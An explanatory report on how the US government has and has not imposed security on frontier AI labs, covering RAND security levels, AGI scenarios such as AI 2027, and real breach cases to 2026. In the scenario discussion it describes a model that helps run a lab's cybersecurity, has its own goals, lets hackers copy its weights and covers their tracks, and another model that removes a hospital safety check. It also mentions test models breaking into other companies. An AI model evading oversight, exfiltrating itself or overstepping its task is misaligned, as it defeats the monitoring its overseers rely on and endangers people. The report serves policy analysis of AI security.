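# Government-imposed security at frontier AI labs: what AGI scenarios describe and what the United States did in 2025–2026

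## What is protected, against whom, and how security is graded

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models of their time, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their models have commercial, military and intelligence value, which gives foreign governments a reason to steal them. In several well-known forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do), the US government responds to this threat by investigating and clearing lab staff, posting its own security personnel inside the companies, and hardening their buildings and networks. In 2025 and 2026 the government compelled far less. Most of its security work with the labs rested on agreements, contracts and requests, and the sharpest exception was an export-control order to Anthropic in June 2026.

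### Model weights and algorithmic secrets

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US policy research organisation RAND, supplied much of the vocabulary for this subject. It concentrated on weights partly because they are the product of the computing power, data and research that make up nearly all the cost of building a model. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

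RAND's other reason was that weights are easier to guard than most of what a lab owns. The file runs to terabytes and can stay on a few servers. Most people who work with a model never need to read the weights, so a lab can give them an interface that returns answers without exposing the file. But a lab cannot easily keep the weights offline, because paying customers query the model over the internet at all hours.

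Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building or training models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work to cover them. Its definition includes new model designs, ways of cleaning training data, techniques for improving a model after its main training run, and methods for running a finished model more cheaply or getting better answers from it. A training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in its inventors' memories, so securing the code does not prevent an inventor from revealing the recipe in conversation.

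Model weights are far larger than the key research findings behind them. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AGI scenario *AI 2027*, compares about two terabytes of weights with one kilobyte of important findings. It puts the ratio at roughly a million to one, but its figures give two billion to one. Moving two terabytes out over a month takes about six megabits a second, the same as one high-definition video stream, and a lab that caps and monitors the traffic leaving its data centres has a fair chance of stopping it. One kilobyte is a paragraph or two of text. Dean estimated that around 1,000 employees at leading US labs had fairly broad access to such findings and could probably reproduce them from memory.

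Valuable secrets can also be small. Experts at a RAND workshop in May 2025 pointed to the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, as an idea compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 routes by which an attacker could obtain a lab's methods. Six were new to RAND's framework, and most of those involve watching or talking to people: surveillance inside or outside the building, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, coaxing details out of a researcher, or approaching a former employee. The twenty participants were most concerned about human spying. Their ratings are judgements, not counts of incidents, but they are consistent with how small the secrets can be. The study's main proposed defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold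 a complete picture.

### What a thief gains and still lacks

The possible thieves include hobbyist hackers, criminal gangs, rival companies, disgruntled employees and foreign intelligence services. US officials worry most openly about foreign governments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the June 2026 order against Anthropic by citing the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy its models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). His concern was access to the models, which a thief would have without permission.

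Stolen weights are useful at once. According to RAND, the thief would need only two other things, computing power to run the model and the model's architecture. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the thief might work out the architecture from the stolen file. The thief can then retrain the model to drop its safeguards, and the lab can neither monitor the copy nor switch it off.

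Although answering one question with a stolen model is cheap, a national AI programme would need to run it for many users, or as thousands of simultaneous agents, which takes large numbers of chips and engineers who can keep them working. The stolen file also goes out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year, while developers increased the computing power in their largest training runs about fivefold a year. Together, these rates raise the effective computing power behind frontier models more than tenfold a year, and a thief who cannot train a successor falls behind at roughly that pace.

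Unlike stolen weights, stolen methods give the thief nothing to run on the first day, but the thief can apply them to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Anyone who had stolen it before publication could have improved each language model they went on to train. To benefit, the thief must already have chips, data and skilled engineers. Methods are therefore worth most to a country or company that already does serious AI development, while a criminal group would get more out of the weights. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them.

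If a model can do AI research, there is strong reason to doubt that its stolen weights lose their value so quickly, because the thief can use the model to build the next version. Dean expects labs to tighten security at about the point where their models speed up research, because from then on a lead can compound. The protection a model deserves therefore depends heavily on how much of its successor it could build.

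A developer can also copy a stronger model's ability without access to its weights, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation, and it could narrow a lab's lead even if the lab guarded its weights perfectly.

### Five classes of attacker, five Security Levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation and matched each class with a Security Level (SL) that should withstand it. It drew on published evidence and on interviews with more than 30 experts from labs, government and the security industry.

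| Level | Attacker it should withstand | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | About ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million |
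| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | About 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The budgets cover spending on one operation and exclude whatever the attacker already has. A state service starts with hacking tools, access to communications networks and legal cover that it may have built up over decades, so having $10 million to spend does not by itself make a gang an SL4 threat. RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable nations can mount SL4 operations more than 100 times a year but reserve SL5 operations for a handful of targets. A lab at SL4 should therefore withstand most of a foreign service's routine attacks, and it needs SL5 if it has become one of those few targets.

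An employee acting alone has little money and no team, but RAND put insiders in the third row because defending against someone with authorised access takes about as much investment as defending against a capable criminal group. A lab at SL2 may therefore have done everything right against outside hackers and still have no dependable defence against its own staff. A spy whom a foreign service has placed or coerced is a greater threat because they combine an employee's access with a state's resources.

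RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum measures that a lab at that level would probably have in place. The lists are cumulative, and they are guidance, not a certification scheme. Implementing most of a list may achieve little, because an attacker needs only one open route, such as a badly guarded door or a forgotten second copy of the weights, to get around strong software defences.

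The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but less on the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's wording reflects this disagreement: systems at the lower levels can "likely thwart" their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. A claim that a lab has reached SL2 is therefore fairly easy to interpret, but people can disagree about what would count as SL4 or SL5. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024, and *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the nonprofit SL5 Task Force, likewise places current best practice at the labs below it.

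A security level also means little unless the asset is specified. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use separate scales for weights and for methods, and note that a lab could reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. A year earlier, Dean had made the same distinction and set a numerical test for each. To reach a given level for weights, a lab must have a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal them within two months. For secrets, it must have a 95% chance of losing no more than one kilobyte of the ten most important kilobytes from the past month. Both scales grade resistance to theft, so a good score does not rule out sabotage, such as an insider corrupting a training run.

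### Who can require security, and how

RAND's scale grades protection but does not specify who may require it. Five federal bodies matter most here. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps to protect classified government systems. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), its director also decides which AI models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, directs the defence of civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier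 models by agreement with their developers. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the export-control rules, which restrict what companies may send abroad or release to foreign nationals. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, buys AI systems and sets security terms for its suppliers.

Under voluntary cooperation, a lab can refuse without breaking any law when one of these bodies wants it to be more secure. CAISI's testing is the standard example. Developers give the office access to models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most initiatives for managing AI risk were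 still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law.

A contract condition binds a lab only if it chooses to sell to the government. For example, a lab has to meet the requirements of FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services to hold government data, only if it wants federal agencies to put their data on its cloud service. Such conditions can move a lab some way up RAND's scale, since the SL4 benchmark includes compliance with FedRAMP's "High" standard. But FedRAMP exists to protect the government's data, so it protects the lab's weights only to the extent that they are held in the same system.

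A security mandate is a legally binding duty to protect weights or secrets to some standard, with a penalty for failing. A law that fined labs for keeping their most capable models below SL3 would be a clear example. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic was legally binding but was not a mandate in this sense, because it restricted who could receive the company's models and set no level of protection against theft. On 12 June, Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department threatened criminal charges, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same day, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges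 Over AI Models* (2026). Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) that Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

These categories describe legal duties, but a lab may have less freedom in practice. CAISI and the export-control bureau both belong to the Commerce Department, and Lutnick, who made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government, also signed the letter to Anthropic. A lab can legally decline a CAISI test, but it would be refusing a department that has shown it can take a model off the market within a day.

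## How the scenarios put government in charge of lab security

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* gives the most detailed account of the US government taking over a lab's security. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month as AI systems take over the work of AI research. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and his co-authors meant the story as a prediction and said it was not a recommendation.

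### From a defence contract to wiretaps

OpenBrain handles its own security at first. In early 2026 it is at SL2, and its executives realise that if China stole Agent-1, OpenBrain's current model, Chinese research could speed up by nearly 50%. The company reaches SL3 by mid-2026, with no government role described. Late in the year the Defense Department starts buying more from OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research. These purchases are routine, but they give the government a contract it can later amend.

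In February 2027 OpenBrain shows its unreleased Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, the body that became CAISI. It does this to protect itself, because the executive branch is almost the only actor that could still stop it, and officials might be displeased if they found out for themselves. The officials are most interested in hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can work at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, and a staffer writes a memo with options that go as far as nationalising the company. The President's advisers from the tech industry talk him out of anything drastic, so he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract.

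The government's first lever is therefore a contract rather than a law or regulation. In principle, OpenBrain could escape the new terms by giving up the Pentagon's business, and since it earns $35 billion in 2026, it might survive the loss. But it cannot risk antagonising a White House that has already discussed nationalisation, so much of the pressure to accept the contract's demands comes from what the President might do if it refused.

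The new terms come too late to prevent the theft. Chinese intelligence gets into about 25 servers that hold copies of Agent-2 through an insider with administrator credentials, who may be willing, coerced or unaware. The thieves take about 4% of a roughly three-terabyte file from each server, and the active part of the operation lasts less than two hours. An AI agent monitoring network traffic notices an odd transfer, and the company tells the White House. The scenario's technical note on the theft does not fit well with this, because in the note the thieves either fool the live monitoring or switch it off. This matters because the government's next move depends on somebody noticing the theft.

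The government puts military and intelligence personnel on OpenBrain's security team, with orders to prevent another theft of weights. The President also authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little serious damage because China has by then gathered 40% of its AI computing power in an air-gapped zone, which has no network connection to the outside world.

The next round of security measures comes in May 2027, without a new theft. After seeing an early version of Agent-3, the President and his advisers agree that AGI is probably imminent. They think the weights are safe for now but worry about algorithmic secrets, because OpenBrain's staff work in an ordinary San Francisco office, go to parties and share houses with employees of other labs. The defence contract now requires everyone working on the company's models to get a security clearance within two months, which means the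 government must investigate them and decide that they may see classified information. Most employees get one in time. The company sidelines or fires some non-Americans, people with suspect political views, and AI safety sympathisers, who might become whistleblowers, but one spy remains. It can manage without the people it removes because AI already does most of the work.

By August the White House understands that AI systems now dominate AI research. It orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further and wiretaps employees, which catches the last spy. The main narrative cites no contract clause or statute for these steps. Officials also draw up plans to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest, but the plans are for moving computing power from trailing companies to OpenBrain.

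The last step, which has little to do with China, begins in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against the company. The public is furious, and the government expands its contract with OpenBrain again, this time to create an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The government also considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest.

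### Twelve months from SL3 to SL5

Dean, one of the five authors, assigned security levels to this story in the companion forecast. The table gives his levels for weights and secrets, rounded down to whole numbers.

| Date | US lab: weights | US lab: secrets | Chinese lab: weights | Chinese lab: secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
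| April 2027 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The US lab reaches level 3 for weights mostly by voluntarily restricting the high-bandwidth connections out of its data centres to protect its lead. Going from level 3 to level 5 takes about 12 months and a top-priority government effort. China gets there slightly sooner because it has already gathered its researchers and chips in one place and fears American sabotage. Secrets are harder to protect than weights. The table puts the US lab at level 5 for secrets by December 2027, but Dean gives 2028 in the text, after another three to six months of relocating researchers, cutting networks and using superhuman AI for surveillance.

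Dean based the 12 months on a small poll. In January 2025 he asked ten people at an online session of FAR.Labs, a Berkeley centre for AI safety work, what would happen if the US government learned that China had stolen a highly capable hacking model. They gave a 32.8% chance that the government would intervene urgently and bring security up to SL5 within six months, a period Dean doubled. They also gave a 46.9% chance that the government would discover a 2027 theft of weights in under a month, and a 41.5% chance that Stargate, OpenAI's giant data-centre project, or a cluster of similar size would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean raised both of these figures because the scenario already assumes fast progress and an attentive government.

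The respondents thought each of these steps less likely than not, but the forecast has the government detect the theft within a month and reach SL5 by the end of 2027. If the first two answers describe the same theft, multiplying them gives about a 15% chance of both quick detection and SL5 within six months of discovery. The chance of SL5 within a year must be higher, but nobody asked the respondents for it. Dean's adjustments are reasonable for someone describing one consistent future, but they make the timeline conditional on the story, so it isn't separate evidence for the story.

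An earlier poll had more respondents. At a FAR.Labs workshop on AI security in November 2024, 27 of 30 participants answered these questions:

| Statement, paraphrased | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal a US company's frontier weights before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
| No AI company will voluntarily achieve SL5 for its weights unless the law requires or strongly encourages it and the government helps | 17 | 5 | 5 |
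| If AI security became the top defence priority, with over $100 billion, SL5 for a whole frontier effort would take under six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

These results are limited evidence, because there were only 27 respondents and people who attend a workshop on AI security probably worry about theft more than most specialists do. Those who agreed with the second statement were saying that SL5 requires both government help and legal pressure, whereas OpenBrain reaches it in the scenario with government help and a contract. If the respondents are right about the law, OpenBrain's contract terms would not have been enough. The third result supports Dean's decision to allow more than six months, but it doesn't show whether 12 months is enough.

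### Would China steal only once?

Between February and December 2027 in the story, OpenBrain builds two much stronger models, and China steals neither. According to a footnote, Agent-3 is about ten terabytes, and OpenBrain has closed many of the fast connections out of its data centres, so a similar theft would take more than three months. US intelligence agencies are confident they would notice China preparing anything larger.

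One author later called the choice of a single theft a toss-up, agreeing in an online discussion that China might very plausibly have taken Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well. The team settled on one theft mainly because OpenBrain and the security agencies could easily make a second one slower and harder, and because China was only two or three months behind, so it had less to gain from spending months preparing another.

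A reader who commented on the draft thought it more likely that China would steal again. Slow connections protect a large file better than a small one, and he saw developers moving towards smaller models with more training after the main run. In Dean's own figures, the frontier model shrinks from ten terabytes in April 2027 to five in December, which would halve the time needed to steal it at any given upload speed. Another reader asked about distillation, which is still possible after connections are closed if customers can query the model.

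If China steals a second time, the February intervention has failed at the one job the White House gave it. The scenario would then have to include either a harsher second intervention or a government that accepts regular losses. Its progression from theft to security therefore depends partly on a choice that the authors considered close.

### Why two other accounts want the government in

*AI 2027* is the best-known version of an older argument. In *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that labs were protecting the secrets of AGI about as well as a random start-up protects its software, and that only the state could stop a determined Chinese effort to steal them. *America’s Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) recounts that he had written an internal memo at OpenAI criticising its security, and that the company later fired him, allegedly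 for leaking sensitive information.

His programme is severe:

- Data centres have air gaps and guards to match the most secure military bases, and this covers the centres that run finished models as well as those that train them.
- Engineers develop better encryption in the hardware, and inspectors examine its whole supply chain.
- All researchers work in a SCIF, a room or building that the government has accredited for its most sensitive classified information.
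- Staff hold clearances, take regular integrity tests, live under constant monitoring and have much less freedom to leave. Each knows only a part of the work.
- Several people must approve any code before it runs, and outside software is tightly limited.
- The NSA or a similar body keeps trying to break in.

Aschenbrenner admitted that he was no expert on classified security and referred readers to RAND's report for a better account. He argued for government involvement because companies cannot investigate their staff as thoroughly as the state can, cannot threaten leakers with prison, and lack the NSA's knowledge of how foreign intelligence services attack. He cited one unnamed security expert who thought that even if a company made an all-out effort to protect the weights, China could probably still steal them if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought that reducing the chance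 below 10 percent would take something like a government project.

This argument is strongest for deep vetting, criminal penalties and classified warnings, which only the state can supply. A lab can hire guards, disconnect its servers and require two signatures without anyone's permission. Competition is the obstacle to those measures, because a lab that slows itself down (Aschenbrenner's example is a 10% slowdown) loses ground to rivals that do not. A rule binding every lab would deal with that without putting the government in charge of security. Aschenbrenner also thought labs could manage the easier steps alone, and pointed to trading firms that keep valuable ideas secret even though an employee could explain them in an hour.

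Harris and Harris, who run the security consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year asking how a national project to build superintelligence could work. They interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers, former intelligence officers, special forces veterans and data-centre executives. In November 2024 they and some of the veterans toured an AI data centre that had cost about $2 billion. One veteran thought an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's head of security guessed that repairs would take six months to a year.

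The visit is the most concrete evidence in the report, although the method of attack is redacted. The report's broader claim, that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, rests on the judgement of anonymous interviewees, so outsiders cannot check it. Several redacted passages come with an offer to brief readers in person.

Five of their proposals bear directly on lab security:

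- The government would brief labs regularly on threats and declassify useful warnings quickly.
- The NSA would work with all frontier labs, including by attacking their systems to find weaknesses.
- An executive order would set up vetting that is faster than the ordinary clearance process, and would let labs hire and dismiss people on the results.
- Researchers and computers would move to new sites far from cities, where foreign services would find it harder to listen in.
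- A counterintelligence team would go on the offensive against the services trying to get in.

The last two go further than Aschenbrenner's list. Harris and Harris argue that a lab in a race cannot protect its weights without protecting its buildings from destruction, because an adversary that destroys the only secure data centre would force the lab either to stop work or to continue somewhere the weights are easier to steal.

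Harris and Harris would have the government supervise the research rather than run it. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they consulted, including some inside government, doubted that it could manage such a fast-moving project day to day. The government would closely monitor security, the control of the AI systems and the chain of command. It would also pay for those functions, because investors have little reason to. This role is narrower than nationalisation and close to the government's role at OpenBrain before the October committee.

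All three accounts agree that top-level security needs the state, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. All three rely on RAND's report to define top-level security, Harris and Harris discuss Aschenbrenner's essay, and Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both used to work at OpenAI. They disagree on timing. Aschenbrenner thought that securing weights against states would probably take years of preparation, including new hardware. Harris and Harris report that several teams had tentatively concluded that existing data centres could not be upgraded to this level, so a secure site would have to be new. If they are right, Dean's 12 months would be long enough only if construction had begun well before the theft.

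### What the sequence takes for granted

In *AI 2027*, officials see what the models can do, the company detects a theft, the government has leverage over the company, and security then improves in time to matter. Aschenbrenner's version doesn't need the theft, because he expects officials to demand a crackdown once superintelligence looks close. Both versions depend on the other three steps, and rival scenarios show several ways those steps could fail.

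In AI 2027, OpenBrain voluntarily tells the government about Agent-2. However, Harris and Harris reported in April 2025 that people in labs and agencies complained that companies used their policy teams to filter what officials learned and kept technical staff from speaking to them. Because American agencies cannot lawfully spy on American firms, Harris and Harris thought Chinese intelligence might at times know more about OpenAI's latest work than Washington did. CAISI has since tested unreleased models, so the picture of an uninformed government is now less convincing.

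Officials must also decide that what they have seen is a strategic asset. They do not do so in "Plateau", one of five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*. Developers run short of good training data, agents remain unreliable, and by 2027 policymakers and defence analysts think AI will give neither side a decisive military edge. Cyber capabilities become one priority among many, and the government has no reason to post anyone inside a lab. In one ending, a company then makes a real breakthrough and rivals hire away its researchers and learn how it was done, but policymakers mostly ignore it as an isolated success.

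In another scenario, the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the government steps in too late. For a long time, officials see AI as a powerful but normal technology, and the chief executive fends off oversight by warning that it would slow progress and by citing the race with China.

"Plateau" looks less likely now because models kept improving through 2026. The point about perception still holds, since a government can misjudge a strong technology as easily as a weak one. A government can also act because of a model's capabilities when nothing has been stolen, as the Commerce Department did with its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

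The assumption that the theft will be detected is shakier. Someone has to notice it, trace it to a state and report it to officials before the stolen model goes out of date. Stealing weights leaves a trail of network traffic, but stealing secrets may leave no trace, and in *AI 2027* Chinese spies take them for years before the government intervenes. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a model theft that goes undetected. China first steals Agent-2, much as in *AI 2027*, and the White House responds by sending personnel and adding contract terms. Months later Agent-4, which helps run OpenBrain's cybersecurity and has goals of its own, lets Chinese hackers take a copy of itself and covers their tracks. Washington learns only that China's AI has suddenly improved. The government staff on the security team miss the theft because they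 rely on Agent-4 to spot intruders.

The government has some hold over the labs, but it depends on each lab valuing the contract, or fearing the alternative, more than it values speed. One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that he guessed the company's leaders expected a minor penalty at most for bad security and feared falling behind in the race much more, though he stressed that he had no direct knowledge. In the 2026 scenario, three American companies are within a month of one another. All three accept the new security terms but still put speed first, since any company that slows down loses to the other two. Common terms should in theory ease that pressure, but only if somebody checks that each company meets them.

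Labs also have leverage over a government that needs their models. When the White House tries to replace OpenBrain's chief executive, the lab can resist because its researchers might walk out.

In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, Congress eventually passes a law after a model rewrites part of a hospital system that dispenses medicines and removes a safety check, and four intensive-care patients die. The law requires AI companies to give the Department of Energy their frontier weights for national security testing, and provides $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. Congress is responding to public anger about deaths and lost jobs, not to theft. The law gives the government a much larger role in the labs without making theft harder, because it sets no standard for how companies must protect the weights and creates another copy that somebody has to guard.

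The polls and the warnings about upgrading old buildings suggest that security may not improve fast enough even with a willing lab and a determined government. Clearances also remove staff who aren't spies, and *AI 2027* can treat that loss as minor only because AI does most of the research by then. The same vetting would harm the lab much more if the government imposed it before automation had gone that far, but waiting would leave the lab dependent on AI systems to watch its networks, which is how the second theft in the 2026 scenario succeeds.

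### What December 2026 can test

In AI 2027, the government first imposes security on OpenBrain, the fictional leading lab, in February 2027. For 2026, the scenario predicted only that the lab would improve its own security to about SL3 and that the Pentagon would quietly buy more from it. The absence of clearances, wiretaps and military staff at real labs by December 2026 therefore does not refute the scenario.

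February 2027 will not be a decisive test either. In a November 2025 note, the AI Futures Project explained that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI when it published the scenario, and that the authors' median dates were somewhat later. It also thought that progress during 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster than described. Stating this uncertainty is honest, but such a wide range makes the scenario hard to test against its dates.

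The scenario's record so far is better than its critics expected. In 2025 the forecasting firm FutureSearch studied the models behind the scenario and predicted slower progress, partly because it expected government intervention to get in the way. A year later it found many of the scenario's specific predictions uncomfortably close to reality. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits the scenario with foreseeing the rise of coding agents in early 2026 and "something like the fight over Fable", the Anthropic model that the June order covered. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, is also one of the scenario's authors. The second match is loose, because the real government used export controls against a company's foreign users and staff, while the government in the scenario begins with a procurement contract and then reacts to a theft.

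The same team's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, can't serve as a further test because, as Kokotajlo told Lawfare, it is a recommendation and assumes that the government follows it.

A fairer test of *AI 2027* is how the government responds to a model theft, whenever it happens. The scenario implies that if a lab detected the theft of a frontier model, traced it to China and told the White House, government staff and tougher contract terms would follow within weeks. A confirmed theft with no such response would count heavily against the scenario.

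## Whether breaches from 2023 to 2026 led to government requirements

In *AI 2027*, the White House puts military and intelligence personnel on OpenBrain's security team after Chinese spies steal a model. Several breaches at real labs became public between 2023 and early December 2026, but none had a comparable result. Federal prosecutors charged one thief, the State Department sanctioned companies connected to him, three agencies published a warning about Chinese developers, and members of Congress proposed new laws. None of these steps required a lab to protect its weights or secrets to any standard.

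News reports often don't distinguish between theft of weights, theft of secrets, distillation and misuse. In misuse, the model stays at the lab, but someone uses it for something the lab forbids or uses it without permission.

| Case | Kind of event | Who made it public | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Leak of weights that Meta had shared with researchers | Anonymous users online, March 2023 | Letter from two senators |
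| OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | Theft of secrets | Press, July 2024 | None known |
| Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–2023 | Theft of secrets about chips and data centres | Federal indictment, March 2024 | Prosecution, then sanctions on five Chinese companies |
| Claude used for spying, 2025 | Misuse | Anthropic, November 2025 | House committee asked Anthropic to testify |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Misuse, by people with no right of access | Press, April 2026 | None known |
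| OpenAI's test models, 2026 | None of the four: the models broke into other companies | Hugging Face, then OpenAI, July 2026 | Bill in Congress |
| Chinese developers, since late 2024 | Distillation | OpenAI, January 2025, about DeepSeek | Advisory in September 2026 |

### No confirmed theft of a frontier model

The second International AI Safety Report found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. None of the cases that came to light in 2026 involved stolen weights, and no lab or government appears to have confirmed such a theft by early December of that year.

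The LLaMA leak is the closest case, but it is a poor test of how Washington would react if a lab lost a model it meant to keep private. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the files on the message board 4chan, without having to break into Meta. That June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how it had weighed the risks. In July, Meta made the next version, Llama 2, available for almost anyone to download.

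### Secrets taken from OpenAI and Google

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their latest work, and took details of how the company designed its technology. The New York Times reported the intrusion in July 2024. The hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, which is somewhat reassuring about the security of the weights. It is much less reassuring about the company's methods, because researchers discuss those among themselves.

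OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the breach a national security matter and did not tell the FBI. They may have been right, but this meant that the company alone decided whether the government would know about the breach and could respond. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain instead calls the White House, and the rest of the government's intervention depends on that call.

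Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. While still employed at Google, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up around June 2022, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own AI company in China. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

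According to the indictment, he copied text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

The files Ding stole from Google covered its custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the networking cards that link them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The Justice Department does not mention model weights in its account of the stolen secrets. Ding told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, which would have taken more chips, money and engineers than an early-stage company usually has. The theft was serious for Google, but it could not have given China a working copy of a frontier model, which is what China gets by stealing Agent-2 in the scenario.

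Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. In February 2025 they raised the charges to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. A jury convicted him on all fourteen in January 2026. The department called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

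On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The law requires proof that the thief intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria found too little evidence of either. The jury had heard that Ding applied for a government talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he planned to help China reach an international level of computing power. Chhabria upheld the convictions for trade-secret theft, although he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

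On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution for Google's losses (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department wants the espionage counts reinstated (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*), and Ding is contesting his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

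On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. It also sanctioned MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had given the company seed money in exchange for a stake, and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" in response. Google faced no charges and no new security duties.

### Misused and escaped models

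Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations. A few of the attempts succeeded. The hackers used Claude through accounts and never had the model's weights, so Anthropic could close the accounts. A House committee asked the company to testify the next month, but a hearing does not oblige a company to make changes.

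In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The group got in through one of Anthropic's vendors. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the intruders had reached its own systems. The Commerce Department's June order covered a later Mythos model, but it followed a reported flaw in safeguards, not the vendor breach.

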